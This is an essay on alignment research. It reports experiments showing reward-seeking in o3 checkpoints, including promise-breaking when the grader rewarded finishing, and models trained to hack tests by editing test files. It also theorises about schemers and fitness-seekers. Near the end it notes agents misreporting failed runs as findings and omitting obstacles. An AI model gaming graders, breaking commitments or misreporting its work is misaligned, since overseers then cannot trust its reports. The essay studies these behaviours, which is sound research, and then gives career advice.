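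On average, the checkpoints sided with the grader, and the gap grew over the run in every pairing that included the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, whereas a general increase in obedience to whatever the documents described would have widened those gaps too.

The size of the effect varied between tests. The gap clearly grew on short Python problems, but on agentic programming exercises the estimated probability that it had grown was only 60% to 81%, depending on the rival party. Those exercises are among the more ordinary of the 14 tests. Ten of the others involve a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, and the team chose them partly because ambiguous situations seem to make models think more about grading. The average across all the tests may therefore overstate how much the grader matters in routine work.

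A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model needed a restricted tool to finish a programming task but had to promise a supervisor never to use it. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
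|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. Before the finetuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so documents about a grader that rewards finishing had little effect. The documents about honesty had a large effect, and the model then usually kept its promise, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model is pressured to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

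In one transcript, the late checkpoint wrote that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then wrote "Would grader mark that as a pass?", concluded that the unit tests would fail, made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

### Checks on the measurement

To test whether the gap tracks what a model is aiming at, the team trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each copy's gaps favoured the party it was trained to please. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader instead. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and this copy had learned its new preference least well, so the training may have been too weak to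 reverse the original one. The method is better at detecting changes in a model's preferences than at ranking them.

A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the files containing the tests. The documents did not mention this form of cheating, yet the cheating versions followed the grader more when choosing between list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and loops. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5. So training a model to cheat in one way can make it more responsive to graders in general, much as it can cause broader misalignment.

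The rise over o3's training may only reflect better recall of the grader's preferences, since later checkpoints mention the documents more often in their reasoning. When Højmark and colleagues counted only responses in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of the ten tests with a moral conflict, so few were left to compare.

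Reinforcement learning may also have made it more believable that graders care about quotation marks, and less believable that executives do. The models' ratings of the documents showed no such shift, though explicit ratings may not reflect what a model absorbs in training. A model that is better at programming might also respond more to anything connected with code. Comparing the grader with Python's official style guide would help test this, but the team has not done so. Reward-seeking remains the best explanation of the whole pattern, but the evidence that it increased comes from a single training run.

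### Unfinished checkpoints and released models

The o3 figures all come from checkpoints that had been trained only for capabilities, whereas the o3 that people used also had safety training. In a simpler test, where a hint in the prompt showed how to score well by breaking the instructions, Schoen found that the released o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint did. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also looked for reasoning about oversight in real use, and confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These are probably undercounts, and they include only reasoning that the models wrote down.

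Safety training can lower these rates by changing what the model aims at, or by teaching it that graders reward good behaviour in situations that look like safety tests. A reward-seeking model would look well behaved in either case. Højmark and colleagues point to an earlier study in which training against scheming generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. This suggests that some of the improvement comes from the model learning what graders reward, but it doesn't show how much.

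Released models can have a grader gap too, and gpt-oss-120b's is 33 points. Kimi K2.5's gap of 2 points is harder to interpret, because the documents concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may mean little to a model from another company. To learn about a particular released model, a researcher has to measure that model. The o3 run shows what reinforcement learning can produce before developers try to correct it.

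### Selection by reward

The persona selection model explains training in terms of the kind of character that would have written the response. The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, focuses instead on which motives cause the behaviour that training reinforces. A motive here is any pattern inside the network that drives the network's choices. It gains influence to the extent that the actions it causes in training get it reinforced.

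Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three types of model that can all score as well as possible in training but have different motives. A fitness-seeker pursues reward or something closely related, such as being deployed. A schemer has a different long-term goal and earns reward so that it will still have influence later. A kludge has a collection of narrower drives that together score equally well, such as a habit of hard-coding the expected answer when a test is faulty. Since all three behave alike in training, reward does not favour one over another, and the result depends on which motive is simplest for the network to learn or was already present.

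A coding example shows how behaviour aimed at the grader differs from persona selection. Suppose an agent is rewarded whenever its program passes the tests, and one task in five has a faulty test that only a hard-coded answer can pass. An honest programmer solves the sound tasks, reports the faulty tests, and is rewarded 80% of the time. A corner-cutter hard-codes answers everywhere. If hidden tests catch half of the shortcuts on sound tasks, the corner-cutter is rewarded 60% of the time. An agent that aims to maximise reward solves the sound tasks, hard-codes answers only for the faulty tests, and is always rewarded.

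A rough calculation can treat each motive as an option in the formula for ideal training, so that its share grows in proportion to exp(average reward/β). Suppose the shares start at 90% honest, 9% corner-cutting and 1% score-minded, with β at 0.05. The score-minded motive's average reward is 0.2 higher than the honest one's, so each round multiplies its share relative to the honest share by exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55. Its share reaches 38% after one round and 97% after two. Real networks may not contain separate motives, but the example shows how a rare motive can become dominant if its average reward is slightly higher.

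On the persona account, hard-coded answers are evidence about the programmer, and a natural guess is someone who cuts corners. The predictions differ once the agent leaves training:

| New situation | Corner-cutting character | Score-minded motive | Narrow habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful reviewer will grade the code | Still cuts corners | Writes clean code | Hard-codes answers if the tests look familiar |
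| Documents state that the grader rewards single quotes | No particular change | Uses single quotes | No change |
| A user asks for health advice | Is careless here too | Depends on whether it expects a grader | No change |

The o3 experiment tested the second situation, and the late checkpoint behaved like the score-minded agent. A narrow habit cannot easily explain this, because the grader's preferences were new to the model. The third situation resembles tests of emergent misalignment, where the persona account has explained the results better. Reward-seeking alone doesn't explain why a model trained on insecure code would praise dictators.

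Some results fit both accounts, such as the reduced misalignment when training prompts present cheating as acceptable. If the prompt permits hard-coding, an obedient programmer gets as much reward as a score-minded one, so reward no longer favours the score-minded motive. The accounts are also compatible. Pretraining could supply the characters and their starting shares, and reward could determine which shares grow. The selection account would then add most where training is long and an unusual motive gets more reward than a familiar one. Its proponents acknowledge that it leaves out other influences, such as what a model might conclude by reflecting on its own motives.

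The selection account also raises a problem for developers who try to remove reward-seeking. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training in an isolated setting. A model that seeks only current reward should set the reward to the maximum, which would expose it. But training against this behaviour could favour a model that gives up reward now to survive selection, and such a model would be harder to detect.

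### Aims outside the Assistant

We can't tell from a model's behaviour alone whether its aim of following the grader belongs to the network or to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe several positions on how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant's character explains.

On one extreme view, the network is itself an agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. People often draw this agent as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, holding up a friendly mask. If this were true of o3, the network would be seeking reward and writing as the Assistant because that usually earns it. In a milder version, the Assistant is played by another human-like character, like an actor with private opinions.

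At the other extreme, the network is a neutral simulation engine, and all the aims belong to the characters it simulates. Post-training changes which character appears and what it is like, but gives the engine no aims of its own. On this view, the o3 checkpoints had come to simulate an Assistant who cares about grades.

In the middle position, the network has a router, a simple mechanism that selects which character speaks. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to keep users engaged. If the router switches characters whenever a user seems bored, the system pursues engagement although none of its characters has that aim. In another of their examples, a model must deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could simulate a liar, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. If it switches, the system deceives the user although no character lies. A router is probably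 too simple to plan elaborately, and its aim should be easy to guess from the training. A router that selected whichever character seemed likely to score well could produce some of o3's behaviour.

Reinforcement learning can produce goals that don't belong to any simulated character. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned without human examples, yet it pursues victory very effectively. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect something different in language models. Post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new, and a network that can already simulate purposeful people can meet most training objectives by adapting that ability. They compare this adaptation to evolution, which reshaped the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. Both reasons depend on the amount and kind of training, and the researchers expect the first to weaken as post-training grows.

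They also report that, in their experience, the persona account did not become a weaker predictor during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year. Their impression is relevant because they work closely with such models, but it isn't a measurement. It also comes from Anthropic, which deliberately trains its models to have a certain character. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the persona account could work well for finished Claude models and poorly for those checkpoints.

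### Growing past the examples

The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account for current models but argues that it will fail for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Post-training can select a helpful character with little training because pretraining has already taught the network to write as helpful people. But the pretraining text contains no output from a real superintelligence, so reinforcement learning would have to build the missing abilities, and the network would have to extrapolate how its Assistant behaves with them.

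People's values also change as they learn, but people do not learn by solving programming problems for reward. The essay argues that the extrapolated Assistant would therefore end up with different values from those people would reach by reflection. It adds that much of a model's reasoning consists of proposing and comparing answers, which has little to do with character. Character affects which answers the model proposes and which it accepts. For example, a kind robot making coffee would neither propose nor choose a plan that involved kicking a baby out of the way.

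One commenter points out that people who enhanced their own intelligence would also have no example of a kind superintelligence to imitate, so the objection may apply to every route, not just to personas. Another expects traits strengthened in training to persist as the model improves, without a sudden break. The danger would then be a character that was already resentful or only pretending to be good, and that stops pretending once it has power. A third notes that developers may need only trustworthy AI researchers of roughly human ability, who could work on the harder problem themselves. Pretraining data contains many examples of such people.

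Commenters also mentioned the benevolent superintelligences of science fiction, such as those in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. The essay's author replied that these characters are still products of human minds, so the parts of the network that imitate them may have little connection with the parts that reinforcement learning builds.

The reply about persistence is the most useful for present models because developers can test it. They can measure a trait such as honesty at intervals through a long training run and check whether it persists as ability grows. In the o3 run, which did nothing to protect honesty, the model's honesty came to depend much more on the grader. This supports the concern in the essay that reward can reshape a character, but it does not show what happens when developers train character alongside ability.

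### Reward-seeking as a persona

Reward-seeking might itself be a human-like character. Pretraining text is full of students who guess what the examiner wants, and recent text also describes how developers grade language models. Reinforcement learning could have selected the character of an anxious exam-taker. Some of the o3 transcripts fit this idea. In one, the late checkpoint reasoned that "as ChatGPT", it must produce code that would score well with the graders. It was reasoning as a character would, from what something in its position ought to do.

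If this explanation can absorb any result, it is worthless. It has to predict something that a bare drive for reward does not, and at least four kinds of finding would help to decide:

- **Related traits.** An anxious exam-taker should also check work too often, ask for reassurance and apologise for small mistakes, including where this costs reward. A bare drive for reward predicts these habits only where they pay.
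- **Other speakers.** If the aim belongs to the Assistant, it should fade when the network writes as someone else, such as a programmer in a story who despises tests. If that programmer's code also follows the grader's preferred style, the aim has spread beyond the Assistant.
- **Internal features.** Researchers could look for features that respond to nervous students in ordinary text. If suppressing these features shrinks the grader gap, the network is reusing a human character.
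- **Earlier training.** Adding stories about AIs that do good work regardless of grades should reduce the later gap if the network is choosing among characters. If the same reinforcement learning produces the same gap anyway, reward matters more than the available examples.

The test with other speakers bears most directly on the fifth intuition, but a positive result could also come from the Assistant's habits carrying over to other speakers, as one explanation of the coin-flip experiment supposes. It would be stronger evidence of an aim in the network if the preference for the grader stayed equally strong across very different characters, including ones with a clear reason to defy the grader.

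Honest tests that offer the chance to change the recorded mark could also separate the two explanations. A student who wants to pass may still regard changing the mark as cheating, whereas a model that cares only about reward would change it. But a suspicious model may not believe the offer. Schoen describes the late o3 checkpoint reasoning through several layers of what the testers might want it to think, and treating a warning of human review as a bluff.

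The answer would affect what developers should do. If reward-seeking is a character the model plays, better examples and training that explains good behaviour might displace it, as they reduced blackmail in Claude. If it is an aim that any network acquires when rewarded enough, developers would have to change what the graders reward. In the meantime, the two possibilities are equally serious for safety, because the model may break rules for a higher score in either case.

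## Which skills a new researcher should invest in

A new alignment researcher has limited time, and hours spent prompting base models are hours not spent learning reinforcement learning or building tests for agents. One rough way to compare skills is by the time they save:

net gain = s · w − h

The net gain from learning a skill is the hours of research it saves each week, multiplied by the number of weeks it stays useful, minus the hours it takes to learn. If the first 20 hours with base models save half an hour a week for 100 weeks, by preventing a few badly designed experiments, the net gain is 30 hours. janus spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3. A newcomer who practised for another 280 hours would have to save a further 2.8 hours a week over the same 100 weeks to break even. It is therefore consistent to favour the first 20 hours and oppose the next 280, and people who disagree about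 base-model practice may have different amounts in mind.

The formula leaves out the chance that long practice leads to a new idea, as it did for janus. That chance is hard to estimate and probably small for any one person.

### Seven skills in three months

The table divides 480 hours, or about twelve working weeks, among seven skills for a researcher who can already program in Python. The hours are rough judgements, because nobody has measured how long these skills take to learn.

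| Skill | Hours | Main use now | What could make it less useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting base models | 30 | Finding out what pretraining contributed to a behaviour | Fewer released base models |
| Reading many transcripts | 60 | Noticing behaviour nobody thought to test for | Reasoning that is empty or leaves out motives |
| Designing training data and synthetic documents | 80 | Changing a model's character or beliefs | Models that recognise invented documents |
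| Resampling | 40 | Finding which step changed an outcome | Closed interfaces and the cost of long agent runs |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | Predicting what a reward will favour | New algorithms, though the basic mathematics changes slowly |
| Building training environments and inspecting them for reward hacking | 120 | Training and testing agents | Agents that can do this reliably |
| Running agents | 50 | Most programming and data analysis | Frequent changes in the tools |

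Reading transcripts takes almost no preparation. A researcher who spends three minutes on each can read 1,200 in 60 hours, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs once in 400 transcripts. A keyword search is faster, but the researcher must already know which word to look for, such as o3's "scoreboard".

A newcomer needs fairly little reinforcement learning theory, mainly the formula for ideal training. Running GRPO on a small model shows how real training departs from that formula. The practical skills take longer to learn than the theory because training runs fail for many mundane reasons.

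Environments deserve the most time because they determine what the reward favours. A good first project is a set of 50 small programming tasks, ten of which have a faulty test that a program can pass only by cheating. Any pass on those ten is a reward hack. The researcher has a model attempt each task several times, reads the attempts that passed, and counts how many actually solved the problem. Finding shortcuts in the other 40 tasks is the useful practice, because the researcher did not plant them.

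This skill is useful for studying current models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, but it agrees with the measurements of o3's training.

Data design also depends more on careful thought than on volume, as Anthropic's work on blackmail showed. A beginner can try the two-copy comparison behind the o3 results with a small model and a few hundred invented documents for each copy. Resampling needs fewer hours because it is simple to program, and most of the difficulty is in choosing a fair comparison.

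### The case for base-model practice

Some defenders of the simulator view say that doing alignment research without it is like doing biology without evolution. This comparison overstates the theory's value, since nobody used it to predict emergent misalignment. Biology students also learn about evolution from textbooks, and few run breeding experiments. So even if the comparison is right, it mainly supports learning the simulator view's ideas, which takes an afternoon.

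A better argument for practice is that someone who relied on the published scores would have underestimated GPT-3. In its early papers, OpenAI measured GPT-3 partly by how well it answered questions in its prompt. janus got better results on sorting lists by making the prompt look like a demonstration of Python's sort function.

Researchers can still make the same mistake, and it now affects claims about reinforcement learning. As Olmo's two-token cue showed, a researcher who prompts a base model badly will credit training with abilities the base model already had. Anyone who compares a trained model with its base model needs enough practice prompting base models to make the comparison fair.

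Two pieces from 2026 recommend studying language models as a naturalist would. *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* (Salamon, 2026) describes informal experiments with Claude and Qwen. With Claude's help, Salamon took less than an hour to get access on a remote server and have two copies of Claude exchange messages. Larissa Schiavo, whom Mark Carrigan quotes in *Naturalism in the study of LLMs*, compares the approach to Jane Goodall's life among chimpanzees. Schiavo says good naturalists name the patterns they notice and pass questions to people who can run controlled tests. Schiavo also thinks observation matters more now that models can recognise evaluations.

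Both pieces argue for spending time with models, but neither focuses on base models. Salamon worked with chat models and had not yet tried Pythia, an older family of open base models.

A base model could help explain one of Salamon's observations. Claude and Qwen kept writing stories featuring a character whose skills nobody around them needed. Salamon thought this echoed the models' own situation, but acknowledged that it might just be the most common kind of story. Sampling 50 stories from Qwen's base model and 50 from the chat version, with similar openings, would help test these explanations. If both write this story equally often, pretraining is probably the source. If only the chat version does, post-training introduced or strengthened the theme, though perhaps for a reason other than Salamon's.

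### The case against

Few research jobs involve prompting base models, apart from pretraining work and studies that compare training stages. Even janus's recent research is mostly about chat models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer the public the base models behind their strongest systems, so outsiders have to practise on smaller or older ones.

Some of the habits also mislead, such as adding worked examples to a reasoning model's prompt or expecting Olmo to continue a recipe as a cook would. Researchers can easily correct these errors by testing each habit on the new model, but people rarely do so when they think they already know the answer.

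Long, close contact with models may also affect a researcher's judgement. A commenter on Salamon's post worries that people who study models in Goodall's manner come to find the outputs more meaningful than they are. The commenter says this worry rests on only one or two cases. Another commenter gave a language model a name and an anime face, used it every day, and after about a week had a gut feeling that something about it was real. Models also tend to follow a user's lead, so a researcher who hopes for a certain answer may lead the model to give it. A simple precaution is to have a second person classify the transcripts without knowing which model or prompt they came from.

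No study has measured whether experience with base models makes someone a better alignment researcher. The careers of early GPT-3 users are poor evidence, because people who spent hundreds of hours with an obscure model in 2020 were unusually curious to begin with. A fair test would randomly assign half of a group of newcomers to 30 hours of practice with base models and the other half to 30 hours with chat models, then have everyone forecast the results of the same unpublished experiments.

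### What training programmes ask for

Training programmes put most weight on programming and finishing small projects. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team in interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), published a 2025 guide to entering the field. He recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then doing throwaway projects of one to five days, and later working in sprints of one or two weeks. By this advice, even 30 hours of base-model practice should be a small project with a question to answer.

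ARENA, a course for alignment research engineers, had four main parts in 2025: neural network fundamentals, interpretability, reinforcement learning, and language model evaluations. Many of its interpretability exercises use GPT-2, a base model, but students mostly study the model's internal activity and do little prompting.

MATS pairs new researchers with mentors, and the skills applicants need depend heavily on the mentor. Anthropic's Fellows Program asked its 2025 applicants for strong Python skills and a technical background. Neither program required all applicants to have experience with base models.

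This is good evidence about how to get a place but weaker evidence about what makes research good. Selectors can check in an hour whether an applicant can program, but a feel for how models behave is hard to test. A newcomer who wants a place should still put programming and a finished project first. That project could be a well-designed comparison of a base model with its trained versions.

### Base models that anyone can run

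Several families remain useful in late 2026, for different purposes.

| Base model | Parameters | Good for |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | up to 12 billion | Studying text prediction without ChatGPT-era data; checkpoints throughout training |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | Comparison with newer models; the 8-billion version had no effective reasoning cue |
| Qwen3 | 4 and 14 billion, among others | Repeating published work on reasoning training |
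| Ministral 3 | 8 billion, among others | A recent small model from another developer |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Tracing behaviour to a stage of training or to the data |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | Comparison with R1, for those with enough hardware |

At the usual precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes of memory for its weights and fits on one good graphics card. Llama's largest version needs about 810 gigabytes.

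Of these models, Pythia is the closest to those janus worked with, because it was trained on a text collection from 2020, but it is much weaker than current models. A beginner could spend five hours with Pythia to see how a model trained on mostly human text makes predictions, and the other 25 with Olmo 3, where they can trace any surprise back to the published data.

### An exercise in prediction

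Reading a model's outputs can make researchers feel they understand it, even if they don't. They can check their understanding by writing down forecasts before they read the outputs. Olmo 3 suits this exercise because its developers published base, instruct and reasoning versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The instruct version answers without written reasoning.

The researcher begins with yes-or-no questions that have a clear threshold, such as these:

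1. **Careless worksheet.** Five sums with wrong answers come before a sixth sum. Is the model's accuracy on the sixth at least 20 percentage points lower than it is after five correct answers?
2. **French example.** A problem solved in French comes before a new problem in English. Does the model answer in French at least half the time?
3. **Varied stories.** Given the same request or opening for a story, do at least 15 of 20 samples begin with a different first sentence?

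Before starting the runs, the researcher writes down two probabilities of "yes" for each version of the model, one based on the simulator view's intuitions and one based on simpler alternatives. All versions should have the same temperature and enough tokens to finish. The base model receives plain text, and the other two receive the same text in a chat message. Running those two without the chat markers is also worthwhile, since a post-trained model can then behave much like a base model.

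The Brier score measures how good the forecasts were. For one question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of "yes", and o is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it was no. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 90% costs 0.01 if the answer is yes and 0.81 if it is no.

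The score also rewards researchers for reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of a yes is 70%. Writing 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25, which is worse.

The next table works through the three questions with invented results. Each cell gives the intuition's forecast, the rival's forecast and the result.

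| Question | Base | Instruct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless worksheet | 0.9, 0.2, yes | 0.6, 0.2, no | 0.3, 0.1, no |
| French example | 0.8, 0.3, yes | 0.6, 0.3, yes | 0.5, 0.2, no |
| Varied stories | 0.9, 0.3, yes | 0.4, 0.3, no | 0.3, 0.2, no |
| Intuition's Brier score | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Rival's Brier score | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

On the base model, the intuition scores (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01)/3, or 0.02, far better than the rival. On the instruct model, the two score almost the same. On the reasoning model, the intuition scores 0.14, which is better than always guessing 50% but worse than the rival, so on these invented results the intuition would fail to transfer.

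Three questions are far too few to support a conclusion. On the instruct model, the difference between the two squared errors has a standard deviation of about 0.3 across questions. With 30 questions, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.3/√30, or 0.055, so an average difference of 0.02 could easily be chance, but 0.11 would be reasonable evidence. If each of the 30 questions needs 20 responses of 5,000 tokens from the reasoning model, the total is 3 million tokens, which is affordable on one rented GPU.

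The questions should be new, because forecasting a result the researcher has already read about, such as "Okay" improving Olmo's mathematics, only tests memory. Afterwards, the researcher should study the largest misses most closely. If the instruct model ignored the careless worksheet despite a forecast of 0.6, the researcher can read the transcripts to see whether it remarked on the wrong answers or just computed the sixth sum. They can then run the same question on Olmo's intermediate checkpoints to see whether the change came with imitation or with reinforcement learning.

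### Work that agents can already do

How long a skill stays useful depends partly on how soon AI agents can do the same work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

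Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the figures for technical questions and building environments in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and Infobae gives the figure for launching runs in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

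| Task at OpenAI | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

The low success rate for environments is a reason to give that skill the most hours, but it may rise. Between March and October, the odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by a factor of about 2.9. If the odds for environments rose at the same pace, the success rate would go from 29% to about 54% after seven months and 77% after fourteen, close to today's rate for monitoring. This projection extrapolates from only two points. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so part of the past increase may not come from better models.

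A success rate of 46% also leaves a lot of checking to do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam looks at how long a task can be if agents must succeed 80% of the time. Based on company data, the limit is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, while estimates based on benchmarks are more than 30 times as long. A researcher who can't tell a successful result from a failed one gains little from an agent that succeeds half the time.

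OpenAI's researchers nonetheless value the agents highly. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. Skill at writing routine code is therefore losing value quickly. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring said people still came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra, while some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

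The research group Epoch AI tested judgement more directly, by giving models tasks from its own work and grading them as it would grade an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model be the only judge of its results.

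In an earlier pilot of the same tests, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

Someone who read ten of those runs at random would have had a 92% chance of seeing at least one without an answer. If they also knew how often token limits have distorted comparisons of base and reasoning models, they would have recognised the cause. Reading transcripts is therefore still useful when an agent designs and runs the experiment, because the agent's summary may give no sign of a problem. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

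Epoch's results also show how quickly agents are improving, if its October and November tasks are comparable. The best models in October scored 65%, and the best in November scored 82%. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. A plan for learning these skills needs revising every few months, starting with the tasks that agents have recently begun to complete reliably.

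Newcomers are the least equipped to judge an agent's work. Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who write code. Over half described running the generated code to check it, while few mentioned automated tests or review by another person. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced programmers trusted themselves more. People's confidence in their checking was unrelated to which checks they reported.

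The survey did not test the code, so it can't show whether the beginners were wrong to trust the AI. But a person who has never built a training environment has little basis for judging whether an agent's version is sound. For each skill in the plan, it makes sense to do one small project largely by hand, have an agent do the same project separately, and look for the cause of every difference. Ten of the 50 programming tasks would be enough for a first comparison, and the planted faults give a known answer to check both versions against.
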